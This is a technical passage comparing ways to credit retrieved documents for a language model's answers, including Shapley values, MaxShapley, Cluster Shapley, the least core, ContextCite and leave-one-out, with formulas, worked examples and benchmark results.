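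Nematov and colleagues see this as a failure to value the document that links the question to the answer, but the fault may lie in the value function. In their example, B contains both the actor's name and the salary, which are nearly all the words of the answer that a model couldn't have guessed. With B alone in the prompt, that exact answer is fairly probable, even though nothing in B shows that this is the right actor. The Shapley value then divides the credit correctly, but the value function measures wording more than reasoning. The same explanation fits their example with two near-duplicates, in which the model used the phrasing of whichever document came first in the prompt, and that document received the higher score.

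Defenders of the Shapley value can reasonably say that a better value function would fix such cases without changing the rule. Computing time is a harder problem. Patel and colleagues consider repeated runs of the model too slow for live search, even with sampling. Nematov and colleagues suspect that no list of single scores is enough. In *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a set of slides from September 2025, they suggest adding Shapley interactions, which score groups of documents as well as individual ones. For a pair, the interaction is negative when the documents overlap and positive when they complement each other, like the coefficients of −1 and +1 in the bridge examples. Once the model has been run on all 1,024 coalitions, these extra scores can be computed without running it again.

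## The case for building a simpler value function

Running a model on every coalition is affordable in an experiment but not in a busy search engine. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the cost for questions about Amazon products. Eight retrieved reviews form 255 non-empty coalitions. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a summary and then graded it four times, at a total cost of about $1.30 per question. The search company Perplexity handled over 400 million questions a month in 2025, so exact scores for all of them would have cost more than $520 million a month. A much cheaper open model would reduce that to about $8.3 million a month, which was still roughly Perplexity's entire monthly revenue at the time.

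The values from all these runs are also noisy. A model may write a different summary from the same reviews, and a judge may give the same summary a different grade. Ye and Yoganarasimhan attribute about 53% of the variance to the summaries and 47% to the grades. Patel and colleagues add that a judge can give very different grades to two answers that mean the same thing. They propose a value function that needs no repeated runs and that a publisher can check.

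### Credit for supporting a key point

The MaxShapley method starts from the finished answer. It needs only the question, the answer and the retrieved texts, so an outside auditor could run it without access to the model that wrote the answer. A judge model splits the answer into key points, which are the separate facts it rests on, and then removes any duplicates. For example, one test question is which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The key points are that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer and that Temple served as Chief of Protocol of the United States.

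Next, the judge compares every text with every key point and gives each pair a support score between 0 and 1. A text that is merely on the same topic scores 0. One with some relevant information but no key details scores 0.3, one with most of the information scores 0.7, and one that states everything scores 1. For six texts and three key points, the judge makes 18 judgements, which the software can batch into a few calls.

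Write $s_{ij}$ for the support that text $i$ gives to key point $j$, and $w_j$ for the weight of that key point. The value of a coalition is

$$v(S) = \sum_{j} w_j \max_{i \in S} s_{ij},$$

where the maximum over an empty coalition is 0. Each key point counts for as much as its best supporter in the coalition. Texts that support different facts add to one another, while texts that support the same fact compete. In their tests, Patel and colleagues gave all key points the same weight.

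This value function is a sum with one term per key point, so by additivity we can solve a separate game for each key point and add up the results. In each game, a coalition's value is the highest support score among its texts. To solve a game, we draw a bar for each text from 0 up to its support score and cut the scale into thin slices. A coalition earns a slice if at least one of its texts has a bar that reaches it. The $k$ texts that reach a slice each get $1/k$ of it, just as the two texts that could each answer the bridge question split its credit equally. A text's credit in the game is the sum of its shares.

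There is no need to handle the slices one by one, because the number of texts that reach a slice changes only where a bar ends. If we sort the $m$ support scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(m)}$, and set $s_{(0)} = 0$, the text in position $r$ receives

$$\phi_{(r)} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \frac{s_{(\ell)} - s_{(\ell-1)}}{m - \ell + 1}.$$

Sorting the list and going through it once gives every text's exact score. The running time grows as $m \log m$, compared with $2^m$ for evaluating every coalition.

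Suppose texts A, B and C have support scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 for the first key point. A and B both cover the range from 0 to 0.6, so they get 0.3 each. Only A covers the range from 0.6 to 0.9, which brings its credit to 0.6. Their scores for the second key point are 0, 0.4 and 0.8. B and C split the first 0.4 equally, and C gets the remaining 0.4.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for key point 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | |
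| Credit for key point 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Support for key point 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |
| Credit for key point 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value, equal weights | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out score, equal weights | 0.15 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

B isn't the best source for either fact, so removing it doesn't lower the total value in this game and its leave-one-out score is 0. But B is the most useful text on its own, worth 0.5 compared with 0.45 for A and 0.4 for C. Its Shapley value of 0.25 takes both cases into account. B's publisher could redo the calculation by hand, and if it thought the judge had undervalued its page, it could dispute the 0.6 or the 0.4.

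Patel and colleagues offer an alternative to taking the maximum for services that want to reward corroboration. A slice that $k$ texts reach is worth $1 + \lambda(k-1)$ times its width, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and those texts still share it equally. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A and B would earn 0.75 and 0.45 for the first key point instead of 0.6 and 0.3. Patel and colleagues advise caution because copies of one news agency story would receive the same bonus as independent reports.

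### How MaxShapley compares with exact scores and human labels

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions. They took 100 each from HotPotQA and MuSiQUE, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 95 from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries. Every question came with six candidate texts. The original relevance labels were unreliable, so two annotators relabelled every text and resolved disagreements by discussion. As a second standard, the team computed exact Shapley values by having a judge grade a new answer from each coalition.

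The evaluation measured agreement with the annotators by the Jaccard index. If the annotators marked two texts as relevant, the test takes a method's two top-scoring texts and divides the number of texts in both sets by the number in either. Finding both relevant texts gives 1, and finding only one gives 1/3. On MuSiQUE, with the small model GPT-4.1 nano as judge, MaxShapley averaged 0.88 while using 5.4% of the tokens the exact computation used. KernelSHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to do about as well.

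MaxShapley's rankings also agreed strongly with the exact ones on HotPotQA and MuSiQUE, but only moderately on MS MARCO. All Shapley methods did worse on MS MARCO, where some passages confuse even human readers. Questions that need longer chains of facts are also harder. On the full set of 2,417 answerable MuSiQUE questions, some of which need up to five facts, the average Jaccard index was lower than on the relabelled sample, but still above 0.70.

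On HotPotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley matched the annotators better than the exact scores did. This is weak evidence that its credit is fairer, because human relevance labels are related to Shapley credit but don't measure the same thing, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. For example, two copies of a good page are both relevant, but they have to split the credit. MaxShapley also has an advantage on this test because its judge and the annotators answer nearly the same question, whether a text contains the information. In addition, the Jaccard index depends only on which texts rank highest, so a method that splits the credit 90 to 10 between two relevant texts scores as well as one that splits it evenly. That difference matters a great deal if the shares are payments.

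The shares also depend on how the judge divides up the answer. If the judge had listed the first key point of the worked example twice, each of the three key points would have a weight of 1/3. A's score would rise from 0.3 to 0.4 and C's would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, although neither the texts nor the answer had changed. The step that removes repeated key points guards against this, but it can also remove too much. In a trial with 30 questions per dataset, leaving out this step raised the Jaccard index on MuSiQUE from 0.76 to 0.89 and lowered it on MS MARCO from 0.78 to 0.73.

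### Fewer players instead of a new value function

Cluster Shapley, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose, still runs the model on coalitions and grades the results, but it reduces the number of players by grouping similar documents. An embedding model first turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. The method then groups the documents so that the lists for any two in a group are no further apart than a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. It joins each group's documents into one long document, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's score equally among its members.

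In one example, a shopper asks about the quality of a game controller. Two of the eight reviews say, without detail, that the product is great and cheap. Their exact scores are 0.59 and 0.53. Cluster Shapley groups them together and gives both 0.58. With six groups instead of eight separate reviews, the model summarises 63 coalitions instead of 255.

The table gives the average results for 48 questions about 24 products. Errors are relative to the exact Shapley values, which average 1.08 per review. The first two rules divide the credit without using coalitions, one equally and the other according to how closely each review matches the question.

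| Method | Mean absolute error | Share of the 255 coalitions run |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.33 | almost none |
| Split by relevance to the question | 0.34 | almost none |
| Cluster Shapley, $\varepsilon = 0.70$ | 0.23 | 2% |
| Cluster Shapley, $\varepsilon = 0.50$ | 0.19 | 18% |
| Cluster Shapley, $\varepsilon = 0.20$ | 0.09 | 60% |
| Cluster Shapley, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | 0.05 | 73% |

Grouping reviews helps most when only a few coalitions can be evaluated. In that range, permutation sampling and KernelSHAP had average errors above 0.4, worse than splitting the credit equally, which requires no evaluations. Grouping saves less computation as the required accuracy rises, and reaching an error of 0.09 still takes 60% of the computation. Past about 150 coalitions, Cluster Shapley has no advantage over the sampling methods because most groups contain a single review.

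Ye and Yoganarasimhan also prove a bound on the error. If $\tilde\phi_i$ is the Cluster Shapley score of document $i$ in group $G$, and the group scores are exact, then

$$|\tilde\phi_i - \phi_i| \le L\varepsilon + \frac{\Gamma_G}{|G|}.$$

The first term covers differences between the documents in a group, under the assumption that if two documents are a distance $d$ apart, their marginal contributions to any coalition differ by at most $Ld$. The second term covers the effect of merging the documents, where $\Gamma_G$ is the difference between the group's score as a single player and the sum of its members' exact scores.

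For the Amazon reviews, $L = 2.5$ was large enough in more than 95% of comparisons between similar reviews. At $\varepsilon = 0.20$, the first term allows an error of 0.5, nearly half the average score, although the measured error was only 0.09. The second term is harder to use because calculating $\Gamma_G$ requires the exact scores that the method is meant to avoid computing.

Merging can also distort the scores when the grouped documents are identical. Suppose A and A′ are copies, B gives the same fact in very different words, and any one of them is enough to answer the question. The exact scores are 1/3 each. Cluster Shapley merges A with A′, leaving two players with 1/2 each, so A and A′ get 1/4 each and B gets 1/2. Ye and Yoganarasimhan write that $\Gamma_G$ is zero for a document in its own group, but B is in its own group here and its score is off by 1/6. The merging error is guaranteed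 to be zero only if every document is in its own group.

### Nearest-neighbour models

Researchers found a simpler game for training data several years earlier, using a $K$-nearest-neighbour model. This model stores its training examples and labels a new case from the $K$ most similar ones. Removing an example requires no retraining, since the model just uses the next nearest one. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) defines the value of a coalition as the number of its $K$ nearest examples that have the right label, divided by $K$.

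Number the $N$ examples from the nearest to the farthest, and let $c_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the right label and 0 if it doesn't. The exact Shapley values follow from the farthest example inwards:

$$\phi_N = \frac{c_N}{N}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K} \cdot \frac{\min(K, i)}{i}.$$

The formula works because examples $i$ and $i+1$ are next to each other in the ranking. Replacing example $i+1$ with example $i$ changes a coalition's value by $(c_i - c_{i+1})/K$ if the coalition contains fewer than $K$ examples nearer than both, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The last factor is the probability that a coalition contains fewer than $K$ such examples, if we draw its size at random and then its members.

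Suppose $K = 1$ and there are three examples, of which the nearest and third-nearest have the right label and the second-nearest has a wrong one. The third-nearest scores 1/3, the second-nearest scores $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$, and the nearest scores $-1/6 + 1 = 5/6$. The scores add up to 1 because the full set gives the right label. The second-nearest has a negative score because, in one of the six arrival orders, it comes after the third-nearest and before the nearest, and turns a right prediction into a wrong one.

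Most of the computation is sorting the examples by distance, so the method can handle very large datasets. Jia and colleagues tested it on up to 10 million examples. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023) describes nearest neighbours as the only commonly used model with an efficient way to compute exact Data Shapley values. Engineers therefore use nearest neighbours as a stand-in for other models. They describe each example by features from a pretrained neural network and score it by its value to a nearest-neighbour model.

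The calculation is harder if nearer examples get more votes. The first exact algorithm for this case took time proportional to $N^K$, which is impractical even when $K$ is 5. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) reduced this to $N^2$ for classification by rounding the weights and changing the value function slightly. Lyu and Peng (2026) brought the time close to proportional to $N$ in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*. Their program scores 100,000 examples for one query in 8.5 seconds.

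Lyu and Peng then gave permutation sampling the same amount of time. Its rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.93 with the exact ones for 150 examples, but only 0.34 for 100,000. Exact methods are thus most useful when there are many players. But even a small simplification can change the ranking of the examples, as it did when Lyu and Peng rounded the weights to eight levels.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the nearest-neighbour game to retrieved texts, with the individual tokens in the prompt's documents as the players. The method stores each token with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a token in the answer, it embeds the words before that token and finds the stored tokens with the most similar embeddings. The experiments use $K = 1$, so a coalition is worth 1 if its nearest token is the one the model wrote, and 0 otherwise.

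A document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores over all the answer tokens of interest. This sum isn't the Shapley value the document would get as a single player. Suppose one document contains the right token twice, another contains it once, and similar text precedes all three occurrences. Each occurrence scores 1/3, so the documents get 2/3 and 1/3, whereas they would get 1/2 each as single players. A document can therefore gain credit by repeating itself. It can also lose credit by using different words from the answer, because only exact token matches count.

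TokenShapley does well at finding the source of a specific word or number. On QuoteSum, a dataset in which people marked the passage behind each short answer, it found the right passage 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the language model. A method that compares the model's internal states did so 76% to 84% of the time in the same tests, although its developers had reported about 90% for two of the three models. On longer Wikipedia answers, TokenShapley performed about as well as ContextCite, the regression method that reruns the model on random parts of the context.

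### Exact scores for a different game

A value function can be learned instead of written by hand. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) trains one to rank the sentences that support an answer, then uses the Shapley values to decide which sentences to keep in the prompt. A new value function, learned or written by hand, defines a new game, and the theorem about the four axioms applies only to that game. Even splitting credit by relevance, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan reject as unfair, gives the exact Shapley values of a game in which each document is worth its share of the relevance scores and a coalition is worth the sum of its documents' shares.

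The bridge examples show how much two reasonable games can differ. When A names the designer and only B gives the birthplace, MaxShapley makes each fact a key point and gives each text 1/2, as the original game did. But it also values A alone at 1/2, although nobody could answer the question from A alone. If a third text, A′, also names the designer, the original game gives B 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, while MaxShapley gives B 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. MaxShapley treats the two facts as separately useful, so it gives B no extra credit for being indispensable.

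A simpler game sometimes gives a more sensible result. In Nematov and colleagues' fictional-planet question, the document that named the actor got too little credit. MaxShapley should give that document about as much credit as the one that gave the salary, if the judge lists both facts as key points.

MaxShapley's scores still describe how well the texts support the answer, not necessarily what caused the model to write it. A text can earn credit for a fact that the model took from another page or had learned in training. A page whose error the answer repeats also gets full credit, since MaxShapley doesn't check whether the answer is true. And if two pages report a rumour but a third leads the model to leave it out, the third page gets no credit for that effect, because no key point mentions the rumour.

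Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between support and influence for their own method, TokenShapley. On 1,000 news articles, they removed the sentences that TokenShapley and ContextCite each scored highest and checked how far the log-probability of the model's original summary fell. For TokenShapley, the drop was 1.01 with Llama 3 and 1.33 with Mistral. For ContextCite, the drops were 1.38 and 1.48 when it used 64 random samples of the context, but only 0.88 and 0.91 when it used 8. TokenShapley's nearest-neighbour game, which doesn't run the model on any coalitions, found sentences that influenced the summary more than those ContextCite found with 8 samples, but less than those it found with 64.

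## The case for other ways of sharing credit

Every method so far keeps Shapley's averaging rule, even when it simplifies the game. Other researchers would replace the rule, and the bridge question with overlapping texts shows how that can change the scores. One text, L, gives the designer's birthplace, and two more, R1 and R2, each name the designer. The model can answer if it has L and at least one of R1 and R2. As before, the Shapley scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the leave-one-out scores are 1, 0 and 0. The core, a rule from the same branch of game theory, also gives 1, 0 and 0, so of these three rules only Shapley's gives R1 and R2 any credit.

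### Paying every group what it could earn alone

A division of the credit is in the core if no group of authors could do better by leaving with its own texts. If $u_i$ is the share of text $i$, the shares must add up to $v(N)$ and every coalition must receive at least its own value:

$$\sum_{i \in N} u_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} u_i \ge v(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N.$$

L and R1 can produce the answer without R2, so together they must receive the full 1, which leaves nothing for R2. By the same reasoning, L and R2 must receive the full 1, which leaves nothing for R1. The Shapley division gives L and R1 only 5/6 between them, so their authors could both gain by dropping R2 and splitting the full credit 3/4 to 1/4.

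The core and leave-one-out agree here because a text's share in any core division is at most its leave-one-out score. The texts other than $i$ must together receive at least $v(N \setminus \{i\})$, which leaves at most $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$ for text $i$. A text that the others can fully replace therefore gets nothing.

Dividing credit by core shares makes sense for a buyer who needs suppliers to keep providing data. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) interprets these shares as the prices a buyer must pay to keep the data available, as in auctions for packages of goods.

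Often no division satisfies the condition. If text A alone is enough to answer a question, and so is text B, each must receive 1, but there is only 1 to share. When every group of texts is worth either 0 or 1, the core is empty unless some text is indispensable. If none is, then for each text $i$, some group is enough to answer the question without it. That group must receive the full 1, which leaves nothing for $i$. This is true of every text, so the shares can't add up to 1.

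The least core relaxes the condition by the smallest amount $\varepsilon$ that makes a division possible:

$$\min_{u,\,\varepsilon \ge 0} \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in N} u_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} u_i \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N,$$

where no share may be negative. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) describes $\varepsilon$ as the smallest subsidy that would remove every group's incentive to leave. When A or B is enough, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and each text gets 1/2. When the answer needs both, any split between them is in the core.

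*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) proposes the least core for crediting authors whose work appears in a model's prompt. To break ties, it chooses the most equal division, the one with the smallest sum of squared shares. This rule, the egalitarian least core, satisfies every Shapley axiom except additivity.

One of their test sets shows the appeal of the core. The model can answer each question from a single document, or from a set of two to ten others read together. Suppose the set has four documents. If the five documents are added in random order, the single document gets the credit unless it comes last, so its Shapley score is 4/5 and the other four score 1/20 each. Those four could produce the whole answer without it, but they receive only 1/5 of the credit between them. The least core gives 1/2 to the single document and 1/8 to each of the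 others. It is hard to explain to the four authors why they should get so much less credit for spreading the same information over four pages.

Finding the least core means solving a linear program with one constraint for every coalition, and 32 documents have more than four billion coalitions. Harris and colleagues start with a short list of coalitions and find the division of credit with the smallest shortfall for those. They then search for a coalition that receives too little credit under this division, add it to the list and solve the program again, until they find no more. In each round, they either draw 64 random coalitions or use a language model to pick out coalitions that seem to receive too little. If every coalition is worth 1 when its texts are enough to answer the question and 0 otherwise, and adding texts never lowers its worth, the only coalitions that matter are those that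 can answer but need every one of their texts to do so. Any larger coalition that can answer contains one of these and receives at least as much credit.

The tests used 32 questions from each of two datasets, with 32 documents per question. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered from the documents in a coalition, with instructions to ignore its prior knowledge, and a second call graded the answer. Yan and Procaccia's earlier method, which samples all its coalitions in advance, used up to 8,192 calls. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard web-research questions, the new method with random search reached the same shortfall, about 0.64, with a median of about 2,200 calls. Letting a language model choose the coalitions reduced the median to between 64 and 145 calls, depending on the setup, but usually left larger shortfalls, between 0.51 and 0.80.

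These shortfalls are large compared with the total of 1 to be shared. Much of this is unavoidable when documents overlap. If $k$ documents can each answer alone, some document must fall short by at least $1 - 1/k$, which is 1/2 for two documents and 2/3 for three. The least core therefore gives authors the weakest protection when their texts are easy to replace.

The search method also affected which documents received credit. The earlier sampling method gave some credit to 72% of the irrelevant documents, because the model sometimes answered correctly from coalitions that happened to include them. When a language model chose the coalitions, at most 2% of irrelevant documents received credit, but up to 47% of the documents labelled as sufficient to answer the question received none.

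Rare grading errors can also misplace much of the credit. Suppose an answer requires all of the first 16 of 32 documents, but the judge also accepts answers based on all of the other 16. The judge is wrong about roughly one coalition in 65,000, but $\varepsilon$ rises from 0 to 1/2 and half the credit moves to documents that deserve none. Harris and colleagues use an example of this kind to show how sensitive the least core is. The Shapley value would move just as much credit, so the example gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

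A defender of the Shapley value would object that the core gives R1 and R2 nothing, even though L is worthless if both publishers stop supplying their pages. If one company bought both pages, it would be as indispensable as L. The pages' combined egalitarian core share would rise from 0 to 1/2, while their combined Shapley share would rise only from 1/3 to 1/2. The core also assumes that a group of authors can leave and earn $v(S)$ elsewhere. Publishers whose only option is to block a search engine from their own pages can't do this.

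Removal tests have not settled whether the Shapley value or the least core is better for training data. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* ranks training examples by each rule, removes the top ones in blocks of 5%, and retrains the model. The least core identified more critical examples in the Boston Housing and Diabetes datasets, while the Shapley value did better on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) reports that a least-core variant called ELC beat the Shapley value in nearly all of its removal tests.

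### Measuring what happens when a text is removed

Explaining an answer doesn't require dividing a fixed total. A reader who asks why the model gave an answer wants to know about the prompt it received, but the Shapley value mostly averages over prompts that nobody wrote. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2026) asked language models to choose between two flights. Removing a single price or travel time from the full question changed the answer by several times that item's Shapley value. The Shapley value was smaller because it also averages over prompts with most of the words missing, in which a lone price means little.

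*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a philosophical argument on the same side, though it is about input features, the measurements a model uses to make a prediction, rather than texts. It borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows unusually long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and carries either of two mutations. The example has the same structure as L, R1 and R2. Lipton argued that people prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, which was necessary, even if they know which mutation the beetle had. Leave-one-out also favours the temperature.

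Leave-one-out needs a run of the model for every text, which is slow if the texts are individual sentences in a long document. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, needs far fewer runs. It deletes each sentence with probability 1/2, computes the probability $p$ that the model would still write the original statement, and repeats this with new random deletions. It then fits a linear formula:

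$$\log \frac{p(S)}{1 - p(S)} \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

The left-hand side has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear fit better than a probability does. The weights $w_i$ are the scores. The fitting method, Lasso, penalises large weights and sets most to zero. This works well because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If it depends on $k$ of $d$ sentences, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $k \log d$. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

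Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measuring how much less probable the original statement became. They used two small models on two question-answering datasets and a set of news summaries. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on sentence similarity or the model's internal signals. It also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few runs. When the team hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

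ContextCite is designed to predict the effect of deletions, but its scores aren't leave-one-out scores. If we fit the formula directly to $v$, using every coalition and no penalty, each weight is the text's average marginal contribution, with all coalitions counted equally. This average is the Banzhaf value, another relative of the Shapley value. The table compares it with the other rules.

| Rule | L with R1 or R2 | A or B is enough | G alone, or E1 to E4 together |
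|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2 | G 4/5, each E 1/20 |
| Egalitarian least core | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | G 1/2, each E 1/8 |
| Leave-one-out | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | all 0 |
| Linear fit, no penalty | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | G 15/16, each E 1/16 |

Like the Shapley value, the linear fit gives R1 and R2 some credit, although a strong enough penalty would set their scores to zero. No linear formula describes these games exactly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest checking its predictions on deletions that weren't used in the fit.

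In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, showed how to estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of model calls that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They let a token be partly deleted. Token $i$ has a weight $w_i$, where 0 keeps it and 1 deletes it, and the model pays less attention to the token as the weight rises. The log-probability of the original answer is then a smooth function of all the weights, $\phi(w)$, with a Taylor expansion around the full prompt:

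$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i w_i\, \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i}(0) + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

To predict the effect of deleting token $i$, we set $w_i = 1$ and all the other weights to 0. Computing the gradient once gives the first-order term for every token. For the higher-order terms, the algorithm measures how the gradient changes along several random directions in weight space. Each direction gives a noisy estimate for every token. The algorithm discards extreme values and averages the rest, then deletes the tokens with the least reliable estimates to measure their effects directly.

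The number of calls needed for an error of about $\varepsilon$ (here a measure of accuracy, not a shortfall) grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee depends on an assumption they call stability. Let $T^{(r)}$ be the array of all the order-$r$ coefficients in the Taylor expansion, and $\|T^{(r)}\|_F$ the square root of the sum of their squares. Stability requires

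$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 1,$$

where $\alpha(B)$ doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Higher-order effects, including interactions among many tokens, must therefore fade quickly, and their total size must stay limited even in a very long prompt.

There is little evidence so far that language models behave this way. Liaw and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter model 12 short news items, one of which contained the answer to a question. They measured that item's effect by deleting it and used the new method only on the 11 irrelevant items, where the coefficients shrank over the first four orders. The team describes the test as a proof of concept and notes that with 12 items it may be faster to delete each one in turn. The method also needs the model's gradients, so a publisher couldn't run it on a company's private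 model.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that leave-one-out is fast but misses texts that can replace each other, as it did in the tests by Nematov and colleagues. For each part of a prompt, Mohammadi reports the Shapley value, the effect of removing that part, and the effect of adding it alone. Anyone who has computed exact Shapley values can report all three without extra computation.

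### What the axioms leave open

The remaining objection, from Kumar and colleagues, is that the Shapley value is unique only because of additivity, and that the sum of two games has little meaning when the aim is to explain one prediction. They quote a textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and the null-player condition. Without additivity, other rules also meet the other three axioms. One gives null players zero and splits the total equally among everyone else, so L, R1 and R2 would get 1/3 each.

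An equal split is also uninformative, as Kumar and colleagues admit, because it hides which inputs mattered most when a model adds up its inputs. They argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for models that aren't additive. Suppose a model multiplies several independent inputs that each average zero. Whenever one input is unknown, the expected output is zero, so only the full set has any value and every input gets the same score, however large or small the input is.

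The best defence of additivity is that a text's total credit doesn't depend on whether questions are settled separately or together. Suppose users ask the L-and-R question and another that requires both R1 and R2. If the platform settles each question separately, the egalitarian least core pays L 1 in total and R1 and R2 1/2 each. If it settles both at once, every pair of texts is worth 1 and all three are worth 2, so the most equal core division pays each text 2/3. Changing the billing period therefore cuts the income of L's publisher by a third. The Shapley value pays each text 2/3 either way. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) notes a similar benefit for input features: when a prediction is a weighted combination of several models' predictions, its Shapley values are the same combination of the models' Shapley values.

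Critics of additivity also have to reject the condition that can replace it in the theorem, that a text's score should depend only on its own marginal contributions. The egalitarian least core must sometimes break this condition, because it is efficient and symmetric but differs from the Shapley value. This version of the theorem also needs symmetry, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, correct Lundberg and Lee's claim that symmetry is redundant. For example, if we always add three texts in the same order and credit each with what it adds, we satisfy the other conditions. But when the result needs all three texts, the last one gets all the credit, which violates symmetry.

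Sundararajan and Najmi, who also study input features, focus their main argument on the value function. A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so researchers have retrained the model without the feature, averaged over the values it tends to take, or replaced it with a standard value. Each choice defines a different game with its own Shapley values, and the theorem doesn't determine which game to use.

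The axioms also apply to the game rather than to the model, so an input that the model ignores can still get credit. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model squares an input $y$ and ignores another input, $x$. The two inputs are correlated, so learning $x$ changes the expected output, and the averaging method gives $x$ half the credit. In a model of diabetes that used only three of ten patient measurements, averaging gave some credit to the seven unused ones, while using a standard value gave them none. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can also score zero. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the standard-value version and prove a separate uniqueness theorem for it, with axioms about the model itself.

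Removing a whole document from a prompt is less of a problem than removing a loan applicant's age, because a prompt with three documents instead of five is still an ordinary prompt, while every applicant has an age. Removing smaller pieces can change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions both John and Charlie. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" in the next sentence refer to John. Mohammadi, who scored individual words, had to choose what to put in place of a missing one. For one model, prices and travel times received a median of 19.1% of the credit, but that figure ranged from 16.4% to 24.6% when Mohammadi changed the placeholder or the scale for measuring the response. Replacing the Shapley value with the core or leave-one-out wouldn't avoid such choices, because both also need a value for a prompt with something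 missing.

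## Which texts receive zero credit, and what must be assumed

The core gives zero credit to a text that the others can fully replace. The Shapley value gives fewer zeros, because it also counts what a text would have added to smaller coalitions. If a text scores zero, a payment system will pay its publisher nothing, and an engineer may delete the text as useless. Whether these decisions are right depends on the value function.

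### Null players and cancelled contributions

A null player, meaning a text whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero, always scores zero because its Shapley value is a weighted sum of those contributions. We can also remove a null player from the game without changing any other text's score, as *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) notes. If we delete it from an arrival order, every other text still adds the same amount when it arrives. A search engine that puts five useless pages in the prompt therefore doesn't dilute the credit of the useful ones, as long as the five pages are useless in every coalition.

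The null-player axiom is easy to satisfy because it only requires that useless texts receive zero credit. A rule that gave every text zero, including the useful ones, would meet it.

It is also a choice. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) studies rules that mix the Shapley value with an equal split:

$$\alpha\,\frac{v(N)}{n} + (1-\alpha)\,\phi_i.$$

These rules satisfy efficiency, symmetry and additivity, and adding the null-player axiom forces $\alpha$ to be zero. In the bridge question that either A or B can answer, $\alpha = 0.1$ would give the useless text C about 0.03 and A and B about 0.48 each. A platform might prefer such a rule if it wanted to pay a small flat fee for every page it retrieves.

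The converse of the null-player axiom fails: a text can score zero without being a null player. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and a judge gives 1 point for the right decade and 2 for the right year. Text 1 says that the bridge opened in the 1930s, and text 2 says that it opened in 1937. Given both, the model answers cautiously with the decade. Then

$$v(\{1\}) = 1, \qquad v(\{2\}) = 2, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 1,$$

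and the Shapley value of text 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2) = 0.$$

Text 1 raises the grade when used alone and lowers it by the same amount when text 2 is also present. Deleting text 1 when both are present would raise the grade from 1 to 2, as its leave-one-out score of −1 correctly predicts.

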